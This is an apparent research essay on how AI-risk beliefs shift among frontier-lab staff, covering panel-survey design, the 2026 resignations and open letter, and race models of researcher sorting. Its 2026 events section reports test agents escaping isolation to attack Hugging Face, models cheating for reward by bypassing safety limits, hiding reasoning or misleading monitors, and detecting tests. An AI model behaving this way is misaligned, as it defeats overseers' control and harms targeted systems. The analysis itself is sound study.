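The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so arrivals and departures can't explain the change. Both averages moved by less than half a point, but 15% of people raised their answers by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. The other 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

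That is a lot of change for nine months, but two rounds can't show how much of it will last. On the abortion question, 11% of people changed their answer between two rounds, and almost none of those changes lasted. A person can also expect AI to matter more without thinking it more dangerous. AI researchers probably reconsider their views more than the public does, especially after major events, but nobody has measured how much more they do so about catastrophe risk.

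### What can defeat the method

A panel at a laboratory could still mislead, most seriously if people change their minds shortly before they leave. Suppose the future leavers in the worked example had answered 8% in the first survey, like everyone else, but an alarming experiment then raised their estimates to 20% and they resigned. The formula would give a leavers' term of zero, because it uses their old answers, and a rise of 4 points among stayers. The true average rise among the original staff would be 6 points, since the estimates of the quarter who left rose by 12 points and the others' by 4. The method would miss part of the rise because the change in belief made people leave before the second survey.

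The opposite mistake is possible too. If the leavers had reached 20% just before the first survey, the formula would attribute 3 points to the change in composition, even though they would not have left without changing their minds. The formula adds up each group's contribution but doesn't explain why anyone left. Departures can also influence the people who remain. Once their most worried colleagues have gone, stayers hear fewer arguments for worrying, so their estimates might have risen by more than 4 points if nobody had resigned.

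Employees may also hide or exaggerate what they think. If everyone always understates their estimate by 4 points, the error cancels out and the stayers' change is still correct. But if the pressure on them changes, the error doesn't cancel out. Stayers who believed 12% all along might have said 8% while they feared for their jobs, then told the truth once colleagues began to speak openly. The formula would count this as a 4-point change of mind, though nobody had changed their mind. Dismissals like those at OpenAI in 2026 could have the opposite effect, making worried staff look calmer.

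New employees adapt, so a survey taken six months after they join will mix the effect of hiring them with later changes in their views. If the joiners in the example put the risk at 2% on the day they arrived and 6% by the time of the survey, their term of −2.4 combines a hiring effect of −4 points with 1.6 points of adaptation. The surveys also miss anyone who arrives and leaves between them, which matters when a laboratory is changing quickly.

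Even a reliable figure for the stayers does not reveal how many of them changed. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, break an average change into three parts: the share of people who changed, how far they moved, and how one-sided the movement was (1 if everyone who changed moved the same way, 0 if equal numbers moved each way). Very different histories would raise the stayers' average by 4 points:

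| What happened | Share who changed | Distance moved | One-sidedness | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rose a little | 100% | 4 points | 1 | +4 |
| A few people rose a lot | 10% | 40 points | 1 | +4 |
| 60% rose and 20% fell | 80% | 10 points | 0.5 | +4 |

If a tenth of the staff who stayed at a laboratory now give answers 40 points higher, the laboratory may soon lose them, but if everyone's answers have risen by 4 points, it probably won't see many resignations. Individual answers should show which change happened, but mistakes and passing moods add noise to them. Using simulations, Keskintürk and colleagues found that researchers can often rule out some of the possible histories but can reliably identify who changed only under very narrow conditions.

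### Predictions

The two explanations also predict different patterns, some of which outsiders could look for without a panel.

| Where to look | If people are changing their minds | If the staff are changing |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers | Their answers change and stay changed | Their answers hardly change |
| Timing | Opinion jumps soon after an incident or a striking result | Opinion follows hiring and resignations |
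| Several laboratories | Most move in the same direction at about the same time | One grows calmer as its worried staff move to another, which grows more worried |
| People hired in the same year | Their average changes even if none of them leave | Their average changes only when some of them leave |
| Former staff | They change too, if they see the same evidence | They still think what they thought when they left |
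| Teams | Those closest to the evidence change most | Those with the highest turnover change most |

Comparing laboratories is one of the more useful tests, because researchers who move between them take their estimates of the risk with them. Such moves can widen or narrow the gap between two laboratories, but they can't make the combined staff of all the laboratories more worried. If staff at every laboratory become more worried within a few weeks, people have probably changed their minds. Over several years, hiring from outside could also raise worry everywhere, for instance if all the laboratories recruited many safety researchers.

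Timing is less conclusive. The steady turnover Firebaugh studied came from births and deaths, while laboratories hire in bursts and can lose a whole team in a week. An incident can also cause resignations, so the average belief could jump because of who left, even if nobody changed their mind.

None of these patterns shows that people changed their minds for good reasons. Employees who stay and copy their colleagues will also give new answers. To detect copying, a researcher can look at people who disagree with the majority. Suppose one employee puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% and her colleagues put it at 10%. Alarming evidence should raise everyone's estimates, but if she is only conforming, hers will fall towards theirs. The incidents of 2026 allow a rough test of several of these predictions.

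### A survey that could work

A university or another independent body could run a panel survey at all five laboratories. It would randomly select perhaps 300 staff at each, including engineers, managers and salespeople as well as safety researchers. Relying on volunteers could skew the results because, as Field warns, experts who already care about AI safety may be more likely to reply.

The answers could not be completely anonymous, because the organizers would have to link each person's replies over time. They could store names separately from answers, give the employer no individual data, and publish no results for groups smaller than about twenty. They should write to people's personal email addresses so that they can still reach those who leave.

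The questions would need to be exact. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) offers a good model. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on the date and on how fast AI progresses:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
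|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A laboratory panel should ask respondents to estimate the risk at each speed of progress and how likely each speed is. Suppose a researcher agrees with the median risk estimates for 2100 and treats the two speeds as the only possibilities. If she raises her chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her overall risk estimate rises from 3.6% to 6.8%, even though her estimate for each speed hasn't changed. The panel should also ask separately about extinction and about whether the world is better off because the respondent's laboratory exists.

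Respondents should give an exact number rather than choose a range, because someone who moves from 41% to 59% would stay in the same 40–60% range. The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used ranges to make answering easier for a general audience. Ranges also make individuals harder to recognize, so the organizers could collect exact numbers and publish only ranges and averages.

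Some employees will not trust any promise of secrecy. The organizers could give half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think my employer is making a catastrophe more likely". People report only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has to admit it. The method is imprecise, so it would serve as a check on the direct answers.

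The survey should run every three months, with an extra round after any major incident. Separating lasting changes from passing ones takes at least three rounds. Recruits should answer before their first day, so that nobody mistakes views they adopt after joining for views they brought with them. Between rounds, the organizers should not show people their colleagues' answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how their peers reasoned and then revise. Sharing answers in this way helps a group to reach a considered judgement, but here it would cause the changes that the survey is meant to measure.

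Repeated questioning can change the answers. People may start reading about AI risk because someone keeps asking about it, or repeat their last estimate to seem consistent. Each round should therefore include some long-serving employees who have never taken part. If their answers match those of the regular participants, the repetition has probably had little effect.

An outside interviewer should speak to everyone who leaves, within about two weeks and again a year later. The interviewer would ask for the person's current estimate of catastrophe risk, when it last changed and why, and whether they would have stayed for more money or a different manager. People tend to give neater reasons afterwards than they had at the time, so the organizers should compare these accounts with each person's answers to the last survey before they left. The second interview would show whether their opinion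 changed again once they had new colleagues.

Enough people would have to keep answering. If 180 of the 300 people sampled at a laboratory join, and each later round keeps 90% of the previous round's respondents, about 131 will answer the fourth. If individual changes typically vary by about 12 points, the margin of error on the stayers' average change will be roughly 2 points, small enough to detect a rise of 4 points but not a rise of 1. AI Impacts got replies from only about 10% of the people it wrote to in 2024, so the laboratories would probably have to encourage staff to take part and let them answer during working hours.

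The largest obstacle is getting the laboratories' consent. A finding that a third of the staff expect a catastrophe could upset investors or help the other side in a lawsuit, and an unusually low figure could suggest that the company had driven its critics away. If the laboratories refuse, the next AI Impacts survey could include questions about where respondents work, when they started and whether researchers may contact them again. It would reach too few laboratory staff to produce separate figures for each company, but researchers could use it to follow people who change employers, whom a panel run by a single laboratory would lose.

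## Why did alarm inside the laboratories rise in 2026?

Nobody has run such a panel, but the events of 2026 offer a rough test. If worried people resign and calmer people replace them, a laboratory's staff should sound calmer. In 2026 several worried researchers left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, yet public warnings from people still working there increased.

### What happened, and when

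| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic |
| June | Alex Turner leaves Google DeepMind |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees of several laboratories publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 8–9 September | Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still work at Anthropic, back him |
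| Early October | David Robinson explains why he left OpenAI |
| 24 November | Axios reports that staff think some unreleased models are too dangerous to release |

The early resignations had mixed causes. In his farewell letter, *Why I Left Anthropic* (posted as mrinank), Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic and hoped to study poetry. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns. Turner's departure was more clearly linked to catastrophe risk. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* reports that he left over concerns similar to Coxon's, and that his job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone.

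In July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from what the company thought was an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be unable to communicate. Within a few weeks, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own AI systems had also carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Staff at every laboratory therefore learned of the hacks at about the same time, and many could no longer think of them as another company's problem.

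### Who signed the letter?

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The total eventually reached 1,386, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026).

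thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count from that evening by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of people listing each employer on LinkedIn:

| Employer | Signatures | People on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure probably overstates the share of DeepMind staff who signed, because some signatories work elsewhere in Google, including a security chief at its cloud business. Thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

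The shares are a poor measure of how worried each workforce was. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees at either company were therefore not defying their employer by signing. People could also sign without having a high estimate of catastrophe risk. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, signed while saying that good outcomes were the most likely, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not think the current pace was dangerous. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger.

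Signature counts also depend heavily on what a letter asks for. In February, Google and OpenAI staff asked their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Almost 400 Google employees had signed by the time Engadget covered the letter, about twice as many as Trask counted on the July letter. The difference probably doesn't mean that Google's staff cared less about AI in July.

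### Coxon and his former colleagues

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He signed the July letter and resigned six weeks later. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were locked in a race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

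Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, which fits Coxon's comparison. But he saw the two companies at different times. He left OpenAI in about May, before the Hugging Face attack, and was at Anthropic when it happened. If staff everywhere became more worried that summer, he would have found Anthropic more worried than OpenAI even if the two staffs were equally worried at any given time.

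Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors but feared it would. Like Zarkesh, he thought the company's distrust of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive. He resigned because models were getting harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. He said models that could detect when they were being tested had once been science fiction and were now "just a daily fact" of the work.

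Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the same post, he put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%, which was his own estimate and not Anthropic's. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express reports that he later said the risk from today's models was low.

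That makes Hubinger's statement, which was about future models, easier to reconcile with Anthropic's position. In August, the company had judged there was a low risk of its existing models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, also wrote in a personal capacity. He said AI developers believed that their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He said they carried on because of commercial incentives and because they thought less responsible rivals would otherwise develop it first. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

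The July letter offers some support for the claim about seniority. At least four of Anthropic's seven founders signed it, compared with about a tenth of its staff. But thezvi thinks the organizers concentrated on prominent people, which would produce the same pattern even if junior staff were just as worried.

If Marks is right, senior staff may be more worried because they see more evidence from unreleased models. Or they may have joined Anthropic when it was small and attracted mostly people who feared extinction, in which case later recruits were less worried and nobody needed to change their mind. Anthropic may also promote people who take the danger seriously. Comparing senior and junior employees hired in the same year would help separate these explanations.

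Robinson had worked on OpenAI's safety team and once led its transparency work. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that its failures were becoming more dangerous as its models became more capable. He cited the company's failure to contain its models during testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He criticised how the company works, but described his former colleagues as clever, hardworking people who tried to make good choices.

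### The November report

On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some believed researchers could solve the problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some discussed keeping the most advanced models for internal use.

The sources described two technical problems. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat for the reward, even if that means bypassing safety restrictions. Researchers had hoped to catch this by reading the models' written reasoning. But Business Standard reported that some of the newest models reveal less of their reasoning or write misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, researchers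 are losing their best way to detect cheating as models get better at it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed that staff were worried. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

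Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions another complaint in the Axios report, that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that senior employees are the most worried. Both could be true if Marks meant experienced researchers rather than executives, or if staff judge executives by their actions rather than their fears.

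The report draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but very few for a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI together have about 16,000 people on LinkedIn, so 25 sources would be about one in 640 of them, even if every source was an employee. The report is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but we can't tell from it how many people were on each side.

### Is it hype?

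Some critics think the laboratories exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic's share listing, and many people read it as either a blunder or fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Coxon doesn't fit this theory well. He resigned two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, so he gained nothing from a higher valuation there, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Hubinger and Marks have more to gain if Anthropic does well, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product could hurt it.

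Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips laboratories use, called such fears a distraction. He said laboratories should shut down if their models prove unsafe, and that they would face enormous legal liability for any damage. Liability works well for accidents after which someone can still sue, so his answer addresses the risk of a rogue cyberattack better than the risk of extinction.

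The writer Cal Newport recalls that a former OpenAI engineer was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was evidently wrong about the timing, which is a good reason to distrust insiders' forecasts. But that error isn't evidence of whether the insiders of 2026 had become more worried, or why.

### Did people change their minds?

Some laboratory staff clearly revised their expectations of AI. Of the seventy signatories of the July letter who left public comments, at least three said that progress had surprised them. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years measuring what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, said she was surprised every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said progress was much faster than he had expected even a year earlier,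 and that he was quite scared.

Only one of the 70 comments mentions Hugging Face. This suggests that rapid progress worried people more than the attack did. But the letter was about automated research, so signatories had a reason to write about speed, and some may have signed before they knew much about the attack.

The commentator Andrew Curran noticed attitudes shifting at laboratories in June, a month before the attack, though he was relying on his own acquaintances. He attributed the shift to more persistent models and to what staff had seen in internal tests. By the autumn, Amodei, Marks, Robinson and Coxon had all cited the summer's incidents. The attack probably strengthened a concern that was already growing, and gave people an example outsiders could understand.

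The timing also suggests that alarm rose because people changed their minds rather than because they moved between laboratories, since people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the same letter within days of each other. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) comes closer to tracking the same people over time, since its reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months and found them "increasingly spooked".

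The evidence does not include estimates from the same person at different times. Hubinger did not say whether his figure had risen, so he could have held the same opinion for years. His figure would not have stood out a few years earlier. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

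### Did new people bring the alarm with them?

Hiring is a weak explanation for a change that took a few months, because laboratories recruit throughout the year. It also can't explain why long-serving people such as Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, both founders of Anthropic, signed the letter, though they may have been worried all along.

As laboratories grow, the number of worried employees rises even if their share of the staff stays the same. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks, The Hill reported. OpenAI had about 1,700 staff later that year and more than 10,000 on LinkedIn by July 2026, about six times as many. If all the laboratories had grown sixfold and the same proportion of people had signed, the 2026 letter would have had about 80 signatures, but it had more than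 a thousand. The comparison is crude because the second letter made a different request and had executives' support, but growth alone can't come close to explaining the increase.

A researcher could test the role of hiring more directly by looking up when each of the 867 named signatories joined their company. Earlier figures on Anthropic's growth imply that more than 60% of its research and engineering staff had been there for less than a year. If newcomers made up 80% of its signatories in those jobs, that would be evidence that recruits had brought the alarm with them, whereas 30% would suggest that it came mainly from longer-serving staff.

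### Did it become safer to speak?

The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that people often hide what they want or believe because they fear how others will react. He called this preference falsification. It helps explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many citizens already disliked their governments, but each waited for others to protest first.

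The same thing can happen in an office. Imagine ten employees who all privately put the risk of extinction at 20%. One will say so regardless of what others do. Two will speak only after at least two others have, and the remaining seven have thresholds running from three others up to nine. The first employee speaks and nobody follows. Then the company's chief scientist signs a letter, and one of the two who were waiting for two others decides that one is enough. Once she speaks, the other has heard two people and speaks too, followed by the person waiting for three, and so on until all ten have spoken. An outsider would see the number of alarmed employees rise from one to ten, although everyone's estimate is still 20%.

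John Schulman, by now at Thinking Machines, signed the letter because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that the laboratories might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who also signed, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at every laboratory, in America and China, can see that the others also want to slow down. The February letter on military AI had similarly argued that the government's pressure would work only if "none of us know where the others stand", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports.

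Anonymity had also become less common. Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter withheld their names (46%), compared with 267 of the 1,134 who signed in 2026 (24%). Speaking up had become easier by then, since OpenAI had dropped its lifetime promises of silence and executives were signing too. Even so, nearly a quarter of the 2026 signatories still withheld their names from a letter that both Anthropic and OpenAI supported.

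Hubinger and Marks posted within about a day of Coxon, as Kuran's theory would predict. A colleague's resignation rarely changes someone's opinion about extinction, but it can easily make them more willing to state that opinion publicly. Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private also fits the theory.

The theory does not explain as well what people said in private. Axios's reporters heard more worry over time from anonymous sources, so something besides willingness to speak out was changing. Social pressure can also discourage scepticism. An employee who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated may prefer not to say so after the chief executive has signed a letter about them, so some of the apparent agreement at Anthropic could be sceptics keeping quiet.

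### Or did the public start to listen?

Much of the change was in the audience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares how many views three resignation posts received:

| Who resigned | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

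Leike had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, while KEYT described Coxon as relatively junior, so seniority can't explain the 16-fold difference in views. Lichtenberg argues that the public was readier to hear bad news about AI in September because opinion had turned against data centres in February and March. He also suggests that there was an availability cascade, which Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe as a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right.

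People had also resigned over AI risk before 2026, and by June 2025 Axios had counted at least ten who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns. News coverage made the September change in mood inside the laboratories look much larger than it was. But press attention can't explain the July letter, because most people signed it before the coverage began.

The four explanations probably account for different parts of the rise. People revised their expectations as models improved, and then as models attacked real companies. The letter and Coxon's resignation made it easier for them to admit fears that some had held for years, and an anxious public paid attention. New recruits seem to have mattered least to the timing, although it is impossible to rule out a larger role without staff records.

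### Why the departures didn't calm things down

The people who left were too few to change the average estimate of risk much. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 staff, of whom 500 put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the rest put it at 8%. The average is 10.2%. If 50 of the most worried people resign and the company replaces them with people at 8%, the average falls to just under 10%. An incident that raised everyone's estimate by a quarter of a percentage point would more than offset that fall.

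Departures can also prompt the remaining staff to speak out, although Hirschman treated exit and voice as alternatives. When Coxon, a worried researcher, left Anthropic, the departure led Hubinger, Marks and their colleague Joe Benton to criticize the race publicly. They were harder to ignore because they still worked there.

This counts against the simplest version of Schneider's theory, in which the misfits leave and everyone who stays agrees. It doesn't refute the theory, since these workforces might have been even more worried if nobody had left. Schneider would also expect the differences between companies. Nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed the July letter, while apparently nobody from xAI did.

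Sorting may instead have made staff agree that their work is net positive, or something close to it. Marks, for example, works at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely. The employees who told Axios that their companies should stop training new models may be starting to doubt that their work helps.

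## What does the sorting of researchers do to a race between laboratories?

An employee who starts to doubt that her work helps can stay and object, resign, or move to a laboratory she trusts more. Moving changes the mix of beliefs at both laboratories. Those laboratories are racing each other, so a move that makes one more careful may make the other more dangerous.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of how careful the losers were.

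A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by x ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds x to the chance of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

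s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

With µ = 1, this gives:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that finds it is weak has to take risks to win. The chance is also 67% if both teams know each other's capability as well as their own, because a leader with a close rival then has to take risks to stay ahead.

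The teams in this model understand the danger perfectly and still skimp on safety, so accurate beliefs don't prevent a race. Underestimating the danger does make the race riskier, however. If two teams with full enmity both think the chance of disaster is only 80% of what it really is, they choose a safety level of 0.25, and the true chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

Now suppose that the worried people have sorted themselves into one team, which sees the whole danger, while the other team sees only 60% of it. The worried team chooses a safety level of 0.40 and the other chooses 0.19, but the less careful team wins 68% of the time. The overall chance of disaster is 74%, almost the same as when both teams were equally mistaken.

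### Two laboratories and ten worried researchers

Only the winner can cause a disaster in that model, but two real laboratories could both end up with dangerous systems. Suppose instead that a catastrophe happens if either of two laboratories fails, and that ten worried researchers can choose where to work. A laboratory with no worried staff has a 20% chance of failing. Each worried researcher who joins removes a fifth of whatever risk is left, so with w of them:

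chance that the laboratory fails = 0.2 × 0.8^w

Alternatively, worried researchers may have no effect until there are enough of them to change how the laboratory behaves. Suppose that takes eight people, who together cut the chance of failure from 20% to 2%.

| How the ten divide | Catastrophe risk if each person helps | Catastrophe risk if it takes eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 12.7% | 36% |
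| 6 and 4 | 13.0% | 36% |
| 8 and 2 | 15.7% | 21.6% |
| 10 and 0 | 21.7% | 21.6% |

If each worried researcher lowers a laboratory's risk, they should spread out across laboratories, because the first one at a laboratory removes 4 percentage points of its risk and the tenth removes only about half a point. But if a laboratory needs eight worried researchers before its risk falls at all, spreading ten of them evenly has no effect, because no laboratory gets eight.

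Whether a researcher is right to change laboratories can therefore depend on how many people it takes to lower a laboratory's risk. Suppose eight of the researchers work at one laboratory and two at the other, and one of the eight moves to join the two. If each person lowers the risk at their own laboratory, the move reduces the overall risk from 15.7% to 14.0%. If a laboratory needs eight of them before its risk falls, the move raises the overall risk from 21.6% to 36%.

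If a laboratory changes only when it has a critical mass of worried people, concentrating them at one laboratory is better only while there are too few to change both. With sixteen worried people, placing eight at each laboratory would lower the risk to about 4%. If five were enough to change a laboratory, ten people split evenly would lower the risk by the same amount.

In real laboratories, worried researchers can probably reduce some risks alone but need a critical mass of like-minded colleagues to reduce others. A researcher who finds a hole in the software that monitors a model makes the model safer even if her colleagues don't share her fears, but one who wants to delay a launch needs allies. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave together, while the safety researchers who left one at a time over the following year did not stop the company from closing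 their teams. If the critical mass is a share of the staff rather than a fixed number, a growing laboratory needs more worried people every year to stay above it.

### Worried researchers are also good at building AI

Many worried researchers also make AI more capable, sometimes through the safety work itself, which the example leaves out. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. The technique made models easier to control, and it arguably sped up the whole field because controllable models are more useful. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research lowers the risk overall, but says that people disagree strongly about which research does.

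Skilled researchers could help a careful laboratory win. If only the winner's failure matters and each worried researcher lowers their own laboratory's risk, splitting ten of them evenly between two laboratories leaves a risk of 6.6%. Putting all ten in one laboratory leaves a risk of 2.1% if that laboratory wins and 20% if the other does, so concentrating them is better only if the careful laboratory wins more than 75% of the time.

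The race model suggests another reason to care about who is ahead, which is that a bigger lead makes the leader safer. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If a group of talented researchers joins the runner-up and halves the lead, the chance rises to 70%, however careful those researchers are. If they join the leader and extend its lead to 0.9, it falls to 10%. On these assumptions, researchers worried about catastrophe should join whichever laboratory is ahead, even if they prefer a rival. The assumptions are crude, though, and a real leader might use a bigger lead to make more money.

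Researchers also carry know-how between companies. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps the people and organizations behind large language models and finds a small, dense network centred on OpenAI, which has more moves both in and out than any other organization. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a firm's investments in AI make other firms more productive when AI workers move between them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) examines whether a firm's place in the network of moves helps predict its later performance, beyond the number of AI workers it employs. These studies are about know-how, and nobody seems to have built a model of the race in which researchers choose an employer according to how worried they are about catastrophe.

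It is hard to say whether this movement speeds up the race. Researchers who change laboratories know roughly how far their old employer has got, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues this knowledge raises the risk of catastrophe. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, since none could get ahead. Staff who changed jobs constantly and told their new colleagues everything would have a similar effect. In practice, moves spread know-how slowly and incompletely, so a discovery can still put a laboratory months ahead, and laboratories still have an incentive to race.

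### Critics, norms and trust

When a worried researcher moves to a more careful laboratory, her old employer loses a critic. This loss is harder to see than the new laboratory's gain, because the new laboratory can announce the hire, whereas the loss consists of objections that nobody raises. If each additional worried researcher helps a laboratory less than the one before, the loss is also larger than the gain whenever the new laboratory already has a larger number of worried staff than the old one.

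A careful laboratory may make up for this by setting an example, as 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic did with its safety framework. In the two-laboratory example, if all ten researchers join one laboratory and the other copies enough of its practices to halve its own risk from 20% to 10%, the overall risk falls from 21.7% to 11.9%, slightly lower than with an even split. Copying can also raise risk. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it gave its rivals an excuse to weaken their own promises.

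Sorting may also make the laboratories trust each other less. People who share a fear and an employer can easily conclude that nobody else will behave responsibly. Zarkesh says people at Anthropic came to think this about OpenAI. In the race model, this distrust would appear as higher enmity. With two teams, raising enmity from 0.75 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 33% to 50%, even if the teams' capabilities and information stay the same. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

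They also point out that secrecy, which makes their hypothetical race safer, can stop teams from trusting each other enough to reach an agreement. OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses could therefore either raise or lower the risk. Rivals who learn that they are close behind may take more risks, but laboratories can hardly agree to limit their pace without knowing how fast each is progressing. Having worried researchers at several laboratories might make an agreement easier, since each company would employ people whom the others' safety staff know and believe.

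### How much can cautious people slow a race?

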